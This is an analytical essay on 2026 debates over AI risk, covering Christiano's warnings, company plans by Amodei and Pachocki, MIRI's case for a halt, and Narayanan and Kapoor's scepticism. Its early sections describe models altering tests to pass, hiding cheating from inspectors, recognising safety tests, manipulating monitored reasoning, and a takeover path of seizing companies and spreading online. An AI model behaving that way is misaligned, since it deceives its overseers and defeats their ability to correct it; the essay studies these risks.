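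He then asked what would happen if machine learning, the field that produces AI systems, went the same way as mathematics. The fields are similar enough to make this a fair question. But a mathematician can try an idea without building anything, and a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, whereas testing an idea for training a better model often requires an expensive experiment on scarce chips. Christiano acknowledged that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but noted that it attracts far more money and attention because automating AI research is a major goal for AI companies.

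There is some direct evidence that AI has already accelerated AI research. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, sent researchers to Anthropic for several weeks to examine private data. The reading list in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026) dates METR's assessment to 5 November. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes at length from an interview a few days later, in which Christiano said the available data fitted a rough doubling of the pace of AI progress over the past six to twelve months. He called the public benchmark data "very noisy" and said that, according to METR and Anthropic, the private data showed the same thing. Outsiders cannot check this, because METR could not publish the private results.

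Two months before the lectures, Christiano gave sustained acceleration a one in two chance. By November the evidence had raised his estimate to about two in three, though he described the data as low in confidence. His response seems reasonable, because a system that completes two-fifths of ten-hour jobs still fails at most of them, and running an economy or defeating an army involves projects that last for years. These results make the projection of billions of superhuman systems by 2030 easier to believe, but they do not establish it.

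### How training rewards cheating

The next step in the argument, that training can strengthen behaviour the developer didn't want, has the strongest evidence because current models already show such behaviour. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader (a person or a program) scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The adjustment depends only on the score, so if a model can get a high score without doing what the developer wanted, training strengthens that behaviour too.

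In a programming task, a model might have to write software that passes a set of tests. It can write the software, or it can alter the tests so that anything passes. If the grader only checks whether the tests passed, both attempts get the same score. The problem is worst when the task is impossible, perhaps because somebody wrote the tests incorrectly. Honest attempts then always fail, so training can only reinforce cheating.

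Christiano argues that models penalized for cheating "sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly rather than stop", in the words of Christiano and Wiblin's summary. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose honest work on a hard task succeeds one time in five and success earns one point, so honest work averages 0.2 points. Cheating earns one point if an inspector misses it and loses one point if he catches it. He catches crude cheating half the time, so it averages 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 points. He catches well-hidden cheating one time in ten, so it averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. The penalty makes crude cheating less rewarding than honest work, but hidden cheating still earns four times as many points as honest work.

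In this example, a penalty above seven points makes honesty the model's best option again. If the model then gets so good at hiding that the inspector catches it only one time in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 79 points. Better inspection and removing impossible tasks both work more reliably than harsher punishment.

Patel (2026), summarizing the same interview in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano as saying that closing such loopholes and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. The word "sometimes" also means that a penalty can do what the developer hoped.

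Christiano worries about what this training produces as models become more capable. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026) sets out the escalation he described, in which a model learns to seek high scores, then to hide how it gets them, and eventually treats restrictions, and the people who impose them, as obstacles. His main example was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thinks followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He says it lacked the last stages, since the agents did not treat people in general as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. His prediction of those stages is therefore an inference from the earlier ones, which existing models already show.

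### Why oversight weakens

The researchers expect people to get worse at catching cheating in training as AI systems overtake them, which would make the cheating matter more. OpenAI also predicted this in 2023. In October 2026 Christiano said that training on human feedback was "extremely difficult to scale" and would probably break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so they would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems.

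Judging work is often easier than doing it, which helps the overseer. A reader can follow a proof that he could never have found. But this advantage shrinks when the work is long and its effects are slow to appear. Someone reviewing a year of automated research on a new training method would need to know whether the resulting model behaves well in situations that nobody has tried, which is much harder than following the research.

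Oversight also depends on models behaving the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Amodei conceded in January that one Claude model could recognise some safety tests. By September, Coxon said, models in his work routinely recognised tests and took this into account in their responses. This part of the argument concerns current systems, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about superintelligence.

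Developers could replace direct human judgement with other methods, such as using a weaker but more trusted model to supervise a stronger one, or monitoring the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. Christiano said nobody had yet shown that these methods work for advanced systems, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has a related worry about reliability. He was also chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* summarises his view that the theoretical understanding of machine learning is still fragile and that current safety techniques may struggle to deliver high reliability. If AI systems took a billion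 consequential actions a day and one in a million went badly wrong, there would be a thousand serious failures every day. Most would presumably be harmless in the end, but a safety method that almost always works may still be inadequate if a single failure can do permanent damage.

### From a failure to a takeover

A system that cheats and hides it is a bad product, but to argue that it risks catastrophe, Christiano has to explain how the failure could grow until nobody could reverse it. In his account, AI systems that want to avoid interference would prefer people to be distracted and the tools they rely on to be compromised. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports his argument that these systems could gain control of a company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, with each gain making the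 next one easier. The second lecture listed the advantages he thinks they might have, including hacking, political persuasion, control of drones and robots, and new kinds of weapon.

Zvi, who agrees with Christiano about most of this, thinks many people will not believe the snowball step. He defends it by arguing that if a task is hard enough, taking control of the grading may be the best way to get a high score. If people would object, a system might also have to take control of whatever they could use to undo this, which could mean the whole company and then much more.

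Christiano also gives several ways the process could stop early. A system might stop seeking control once it had its high score. It might rate the attempt as too risky and never begin. People might notice while they could still undo the damage without unacceptable losses. These possibilities are plausible enough that a serious failure would not necessarily end in a takeover. But they depend on the goals that training happens to produce, which developers cannot yet reliably choose. Christiano thinks that if the same sort of failure occurred with the AI systems of 2028, there is a reasonable chance that people would permanently lose control. No experiment settles this, and his argument relies on judgement here more than anywhere else.

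### What "no plan" means

Hubinger and Wang said that there is no plan for superintelligence. Irving, who has since co-founded Resolution, an organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, gave a more precise account in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026. According to the summary by his interviewer, Reed (2026), the leading companies all have broadly similar plans for keeping superintelligence under control, and Irving thinks these could work, but he is alarmed that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, which leaves little time to find such an argument.

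"No plan" here means no plan that anyone can show to be adequate. According to Patel, Christiano similarly thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. He puts his own centre's chance of success nearer to 10% than to 50%.

Using several approaches together should improve a developer's odds. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. But the failures are probably related. A model that could deceive a weaker supervising model might also write misleading reasoning for a monitor to read, and a single shift in behaviour outside tests could defeat both methods. Developers would also need to know which method had worked before relying on it.

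Patel reports that the remaining hope is for AI systems to solve the problem themselves while they rapidly improve one another. This resembles OpenAI's 2023 plan to build an automated alignment researcher. The idea has some basis, since these systems might do in weeks what would take people decades. But people would have to trust safety research done by systems that may not be trustworthy, at a time when everything is changing very fast.

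### Does catastrophe follow?

The lack of a plan does not by itself make catastrophe likely. Developers would also have to build superintelligence before they have an adequate plan, the resulting systems would have to act against people unless someone prevented it, and people would have to fail to notice and correct the problem in time. Someone could accept what Hubinger and Wang say and still doubt any of these conditions.

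Some alignment researchers are more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from nearly half to less than a tenth, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. New models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far arrived in a smooth sequence, so he does not expect any one of them to gain a decisive advantage over everything else. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of alignment research at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

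The optimists also note that models learn from vast amounts of human writing and so understand human values quite well. This removes the old fear that nobody could explain to a machine what people care about. It does much less to answer Christiano's argument, which is about what training rewards. A model can know that its developer would disapprove of cheating and still have learned to cheat because training rewarded it.

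The stronger point is that developers can learn from their mistakes. The researchers answer that this works only under certain conditions. People have to see the failures, which is harder if training has taught models to hide them. They need time to study one model before the next arrives, and Christiano thinks automated research could compress ten years of progress into one. They also have to survive each failure and still be able to fix it. These conditions have mostly held so far, which is why Leike's approach has worked reasonably well. Christiano's view that better graders will help for the next few generations is compatible with that approach. He and Leike differ over what happens when those generations go by very quickly, which no one has experienced yet.

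The step from "no plan" to "catastrophe is likely" therefore depends largely on speed. Christiano thinks a takeover would be about as likely as not if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and he hopes the real chance is much lower because they will not do that. The absence of a plan supports the weaker conclusion that the risk is serious, since people normally expect whoever builds something dangerous to show that it is safe. The conclusion that catastrophe is likely also requires his forecast of very rapid progress and his judgement about how far a failure could spread. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants companies to stop work on better algorithms "right now", which would slow the process that he thinks leaves people too little time to learn.

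## Whether those who accept the warnings should build carefully or stop

Christiano wants AI companies to slow down now, until people have the security, governance and risk management to "hit the brakes later when it counts", as he and Wiblin summarise it. Amodei and Pachocki now say something similar, though they still intend to build more capable models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that began warning about superintelligence long before today's developers existed, wants everyone to stop.

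Both sides accept the warnings about capability, danger and control. They disagree about whether a company that believes them may go on building.

### Amodei's reasons for building

Amodei trained as a biologist and joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought the technology would speed up the search for treatments. He soon saw that it would also be dangerous and had to decide whether to work on it at all. In the November part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explains that he chose to work on AI because he thought the size of the danger depended on how people build it. He thinks the chance of disaster is not fixed, as it would be in a roll of dice. A developer's safeguards determine whether criminals can use its model to make a biological weapon. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside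 it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes, people can make the risks "very small".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a careful company can reduce the danger by building AI, as long as other companies copy its methods. He calls this a "race to the top". The company publishes safety techniques that its rivals can use, and its good practices attract staff, which gives rivals a reason to adopt them too. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that a leading company also makes the whole field move faster.

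Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Amodei has also written that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If it can, even a short delay would lead to many preventable deaths. The benefits are personal for him because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

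These are mostly reasons why a halt would be undesirable. Only the point about authoritarian states is relevant to whether a halt is feasible, and only if those states would refuse to join.

### Why he wants to slow down now

Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception or hacking. He compares using them for alignment research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat, deceive and break into computers, so researchers can now learn a great deal from them. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

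He also changed his mind because of two developments in 2026. One was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thinks a more capable swarm of agents could have turned into a catastrophe. The other was that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing ability to help build its successors.

Amodei's argument about the use of time may support a longer halt than he wants. If today's models are so informative, researchers could go on studying them during a long halt. He would presumably answer that each new generation fails in new ways, so studying one model yields less and less. That may be true, but it would justify resuming work only once researchers had learned what they could from existing models, and he does not show that this would happen in a year or two.

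### Pachocki's case for defence

Pachocki expects jumps in AI capability over the next few years at least as large as those since 2023. He describes AI as "grown more than designed", meaning that developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and then study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain. He calls large training runs experiments and says the results sometimes surprise OpenAI.

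In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki explains why neither of the two main ways of training a model to behave well is reliable enough. Developers can reward a model for following written principles, which often works but can fail in situations the training did not cover. They can also shape the model's character through the text it learns from. This can fail when later training pushes the model hard towards difficult goals, because the model may learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

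OpenAI therefore relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning that models write out before they act. If training rewards only the outcome and never the reasoning, a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, where a monitor can look for them. Pachocki says OpenAI is steadily less able to rely on this. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

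Pachocki still wants to keep building. The best argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best ones to secure critical systems. Later models could stop rogue agents or invent new protections. He says this argument must not become an excuse for recklessness.

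The defence argument is strongest for computer security, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and repair it before an attacker does. It is weaker for loss of control, since the defending system would itself have to be trustworthy. Pachocki asks for "powerful, aligned AI", but he says no laboratory has solved alignment.

He says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he and his colleagues believe it is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". But he says he is not arguing that the field as a whole should greatly accelerate such research. He wants companies to strengthen alignment as they go and to slow down when they lack confidence in it. He says OpenAI will hold back on its own if necessary, but he wants the safety thresholds in companies' voluntary policies to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international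 bodies enforcing them. Until then, he hopes companies will slow down voluntarily.

### Amodei's plan

In September Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, much like an employee's, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI may improve. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that the companies would need an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

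The last step in Amodei's plan is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China. According to the newspaper, he sets out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to the most ambitious, a full pause.

In November he proposed five principles for legislation, described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). They would apply to companies at or near the frontier of model capability.

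| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as for its release, and they disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government bodies or approved outsiders test the models, and the authorities can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable |
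| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators get access close to that of an employee |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A company waits about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator can extend the wait |
| Pacing | A model above a given capability level must meet matching safety standards, or the authorities can stop its training or deployment |

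Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that American states could mostly exceed. A company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Anthropic has begun testing the speed limit with a 14-day wait and has also delayed training its next model.

The waiting period is the most novel of these rules, since it gives people time to study one model before its successor arrives, but it may be too short. A 90-day wait would by itself allow about four rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 60-day wait would allow six. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI, similarly said that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". That seems too sweeping, because a regulator could extend the wait or use the fifth principle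 to stop training altogether, though whether progress slowed would then depend on the regulator.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI's development, argue that any regulator judging models case by case is bound to fail, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might later do. Companies might then carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". Zvi similarly worries that a legal duty to test models adds little unless a bad result has consequences, since the major companies already test theirs. He also expects that a company could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law while revealing very little.

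### The case for stopping

MIRI's researchers think careful regulation of this kind would regulate something that nobody should be building. Its best-known figures are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the co-authors of the institute's introduction to the subject. There, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, argue as follows:

1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability.
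2. Superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

They conclude that anyone who builds superintelligence with knowledge and methods close to today's should expect it to wipe out humanity. They think an aggressive enough policy response could prevent this.

They support the first step by arguing that computers, once able to do a task, have usually gone on to do it much better than people. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Go may be a misleading guide to how fast AI will improve at other tasks, because a computer can play millions of games against itself and each game has a clear winner. Scientific research is slower, and its results are harder to judge. But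 the example makes it hard to see why AI should stop improving at human level.

The third step is more doubtful, and Amodei's point that models pick up humanlike motives from human writing counts against it. People also tend to miss that MIRI's conclusion applies only to superintelligence built with roughly today's understanding, which leaves open that people could build it safely after learning much more.

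The case for stopping does not depend on very short timelines. In 2025 Bensinger and colleagues did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but they would have been only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. A longer wait would leave more time to arrange a halt.

A reader who is unsure about the third step can still reach MIRI's practical conclusion from what Pachocki and Hubinger concede about the state of alignment. In most industries, a company that admitted its product might kill everyone and that it did not know how to prevent this would have to stop until it knew how. People who want a halt think AI companies should meet the same standard.

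The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades companies in several areas, including whether they have a credible plan for controlling the superintelligence they say they are building. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a D in that area, although Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it is not a neutral judge, and the grades came before the essays by Amodei and Pachocki. But the companies' own researchers also say that such a plan is missing.

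### "Someone else would build it"

Developers mostly answer that if they stopped, others would keep building. Anthropic, as quoted by Lawfare, calls its own existence a "calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

Advocates of a halt reply that every competitor can use the excuse that others will build powerful AI anyway, and less carefully. OpenAI and Anthropic can say this about each other, and both can say it about China. Each may sincerely believe it is the most careful, but they cannot all be right. Each company that starts building it for this reason also gives the others more evidence that powerful AI is coming regardless.

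An excuse that every company can use may still be correct for some of them. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is an 80% chance somebody builds superintelligence if a careful company stays out, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if somebody does. The overall risk is 24%. If the careful company joins, it speeds up the race and raises the chance that somebody builds superintelligence to 90%. To make the world safer, it must then reduce the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe to below about 27%. Reducing it to 20% would lower the overall risk to 18%, and the company would be right to join, but reducing it only to 28% would raise the overall risk to about 25%.

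The two camps would estimate these numbers very differently. Amodei thinks careful development makes catastrophe much less likely, and that Anthropic's influence leads others to take more care. MIRI thinks present methods would fail whoever used them, so a careful company would barely change the second number and could only make things worse by raising the first. MIRI would also object to treating the first number as fixed by other people, since the leaders of the largest AI companies have considerable influence over whether governments agree to a halt.

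William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, distrusts calculations like these when the person doing them wants to build. He points out that people had plausible arguments for joining the Manhattan Project, and for using the bombs on Japan, as a lesser horror to prevent a greater one. He would rather rely on principles that limit the damage if one's view of the world is wrong, and that help distinguish a justified race from "hubristic self-delusion".

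Amodei's promise to stop if he no longer believed in safe AI is roughly this kind of principle. Zvi objects that he sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how Amodei would find out if it could not. The promise would be worth more if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would make it stop.

### Whether the race to the top works

Zvi also thinks that Anthropic is running two races at once. It races towards superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, which pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how safe the best practice is, and he considers it woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can raise other companies' safety standards to some extent without being in the lead. If so, Anthropic could have much of the influence while adding less to the speed.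 Amodei says the effect is weaker from behind, which may well be true, but he does not say how much weaker.

The commitment to admit outside evaluators is a good test of the race-to-the-top strategy. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that shortly after Amodei published the September essay, Altman announced that OpenAI would admit them too. A race to the top should work this way, with a leading company adopting a burdensome practice and its main rival quickly following. Yet Zvi finds that neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Competition helped the commitment spread, but it also seems to have led companies to weaken it in practice.

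### Whether alignment can arrive in time

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi attributes most sincere disagreement about AI policy to different expectations about how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do. That explains the disagreement between alarmed people and sceptics better than the one between Amodei and MIRI, who both take very rapid progress seriously but differ much more over whether alignment research can keep up.

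The best evidence for building carefully is that alignment has improved along with capability. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. He also notes that the most useful advances in alignment came from general AI research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was key to making the first AI assistants work, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only when models began to reason in writing. A halt in 2018 would have prevented both. So stopping until alignment is solved may deprive researchers of the systems they need to study to solve it.

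That is a good argument against stopping too early, but a weaker one against stopping now, because researchers can already study models that cheat and hide it. Pachocki himself warns that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence. If chain-of-thought monitoring is losing its value, some of the alignment progress that came with reasoning models may be temporary.

He proposes building an automated AI researcher and working with it on the problem. A commentator on the Chinese business site Huxiu described this in September 2026 as using something you admit you cannot understand to solve the problem of not understanding it, but conceded that scientists have sometimes learned about the world with tools they did not yet understand. People can also check some alignment research without trusting whoever produced it, for example by planting cheating and testing whether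 a new monitor catches it. But it is much harder to check whether the monitor would catch a kind of cheating nobody has thought of.

The same writer disputes the claim that AI is grown, arguing that people choose the data and the training goal and can stop the training, so a system is not beyond control just because nobody can interpret it. This is a fair point about responsibility, and it supports the case for a halt, because developers who can stop training cannot treat the arrival of superintelligence as a natural event.

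### Whether anyone could verify a halt

A halt that bound only conscientious companies would give the lead to the others, so both camps need a way to check what everyone is doing. Employees of AI developers asked for this in the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create those tools. The letter had 1,224 signatures when Zvi endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. He stressed that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and were not asking anyone to change speed yet. Employees on either side of the argument could sign it, as could those who were undecided.

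It is unclear what the tools would measure. Amodei compares his speed limit to the SALT agreements, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles but cannot measure how fast AI is improving itself. A datacenter training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The newspaper prefers a comparison to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

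Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. If he is right about measurement, that preference needs some defence. Enforcing a pace requires inspectors to judge how much better one model is than another. Enforcing a pause only requires them to establish that nobody is carrying out very large training runs, which is still hard but simpler.

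In 2025 MIRI researcher Aaron Scher and several colleagues drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors would track advanced AI chips and check how their owners used them. Monitoring chips is sensible because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them and few companies can make them. The drafters accepted that better training methods could weaken the scheme, since a later model might need far less computing power. They therefore also wanted to restrict some research, although research would be much harder to police than a datacenter. They acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

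The political case for Amodei's claim that a halt is infeasible is therefore much stronger than the technical one. Trump rejected even the slower pace that Amodei proposed. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI surpassing human intellectual abilities, and would pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. The bill would bind companies in the United States, but a worldwide halt would still need an agreement with China.

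### The danger from rival states

Anthropic has long argued that democracies must stay ahead in AI. In its account of two possible outcomes for 2028, the company says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of American controls on chip exports, and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei's September plan therefore combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

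Asking for a slowdown is consistent with asking for a larger lead, because a country that is two years ahead can use one of those years to work on safety. Zvi thinks the American lead is even larger than Amodei thinks it is, so he gives less weight to the objection about China.

A government has little reason to sign an agreement that it expects will keep it permanently behind, and commentary in Chinese media has raised this concern. The writer on Huxiu argued that slowing down means a country that is behind never catches up, and that audits and mandatory standards would lock in today's industrial rankings by law. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Zvi supports the export controls but has doubts about Amodei's openly adversarial tone.

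Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled the race as a game between a leader and a follower. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control, and whether the prize exists at all. The New Indian Express describes four possible results:

- Both players pause.
- Both race.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
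- The leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it.

The newspaper thinks Amodei has planned for the last case but chosen the wrong remedy. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips does not change how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. This criticism is somewhat unfair to Amodei, since chip controls can slow a follower that still wants to sprint. But the model does suggest that chip controls are a poor way to reach an agreement. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" does not help either, because the more each side expects to gain from winning, the less reason it has to accept any limit.

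In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he doubts that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei says, and asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

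The danger from rival states depends on how likely alignment is to be solved. A Chinese superintelligence would give the Chinese government great power only if the government could control it. If nobody can control superintelligence, it matters very little which country builds it first, and both governments have the same reason to stop. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, Amodei's fear of an authoritarian lead becomes much more serious, and a halt by democracies alone would be a mistake. The hardest case is one in which a government believes it can control superintelligence but nobody can. Evidence might change that government's mind, so sharing information about incidents is more important than it sounds. The New Indian Express complains that Amodei gave such sharing one sentence and chips three paragraphs, though in November he welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident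 hotline with China.

Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone who could build artificial general intelligence. If he would, his real objection is to stopping alone, and he has good reason to work with MIRI on verification. If he would not, his case rests on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that companies can build it safely.

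## The case that the developers are mistaken

Amodei and MIRI disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence, but both believe it could come soon and take control away from people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this belief is mistaken. In autumn 2026 they complained that the public had heard only two accounts of the warnings, that the danger is real and imminent or that the companies are putting on an act. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue for a third possibility that few had considered, that the warnings are "sincere but simply wrong".

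### Capability, usefulness and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, meaning that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will change society slowly. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. Narayanan still held this view in 2026, when he said in Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that there are so many bottlenecks between a more capable model and its effects on the world that the effects will take "decades, not months or years".

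A model can do well in a test without anyone being able to make a useful product out of it, and even a useful product changes little until people reorganise their work around it. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it could practise law. The exam mostly rewards recalling and applying rules, which language models do well, while a lawyer preparing a case has to make judgements that have no single correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the tasks that are easiest to measure are the least like professional work.

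Their best example of the gap is a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases doctors had already found.

Adoption is slow even when a technology works. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn on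 real roads.

None of this depends on models improving slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that people came round to their view because they were disappointed by GPT-5. Their argument is about what happens after a model exists, and they say it would hold even if research sped up without limit. A new model's performance therefore neither refutes nor proves their thesis. That makes the thesis hard to test and leaves them relying heavily on comparisons with earlier technologies.

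Critics dispute the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that it doesn't follow that AI will go on behaving like those technologies. According to *Lab vs. Life*, the two sides disagree about whether developers can create very powerful AI inside a laboratory or need lessons that come only from people using it. Those who expect recursive self-improvement think the laboratory is enough. An AI company can use its own models for research the day they are ready, without waiting for a hospital or a factory to change how it works, and the resulting systems might be capable enough to get around the bottlenecks that slowed earlier ones.

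That seems to be the best reply to the argument from slow adoption, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *The newsletter at a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes one from August titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". If they are right, people are still a bottleneck inside the laboratory as well as outside it. But they call their evidence early, and it comes from only two case studies. Christiano's reading of the private data, that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled within a year, suggests otherwise. Agents that cannot do open-ended research could also speed up the rest of the work a good deal.

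### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that greater intelligence would by itself let AI overpower people. They think the important quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think it should be compared with people who also have AI.

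They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people can prevent a capable system from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe. Safety researchers tend to be pessimistic about preventing this, so they concentrate on making sure that a powerful system would be aligned.

Chess counts against this view, since a grandmaster working with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever it suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that much of the outcome in both cases depends on chance and that people already perform close to the best possible level.

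To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions that others can check, but their prediction about persuasion is narrower than it sounds. They discount an earlier experiment in which models tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. By that standard, a model that raised far more money than a professional fundraiser would not refute the prediction. Yet in the takeover that Christiano describes, AI systems recruit human allies, and some of those allies might believe that they were serving their own interests. So a model could be dangerously persuasive without passing Narayanan and Kapoor's test.

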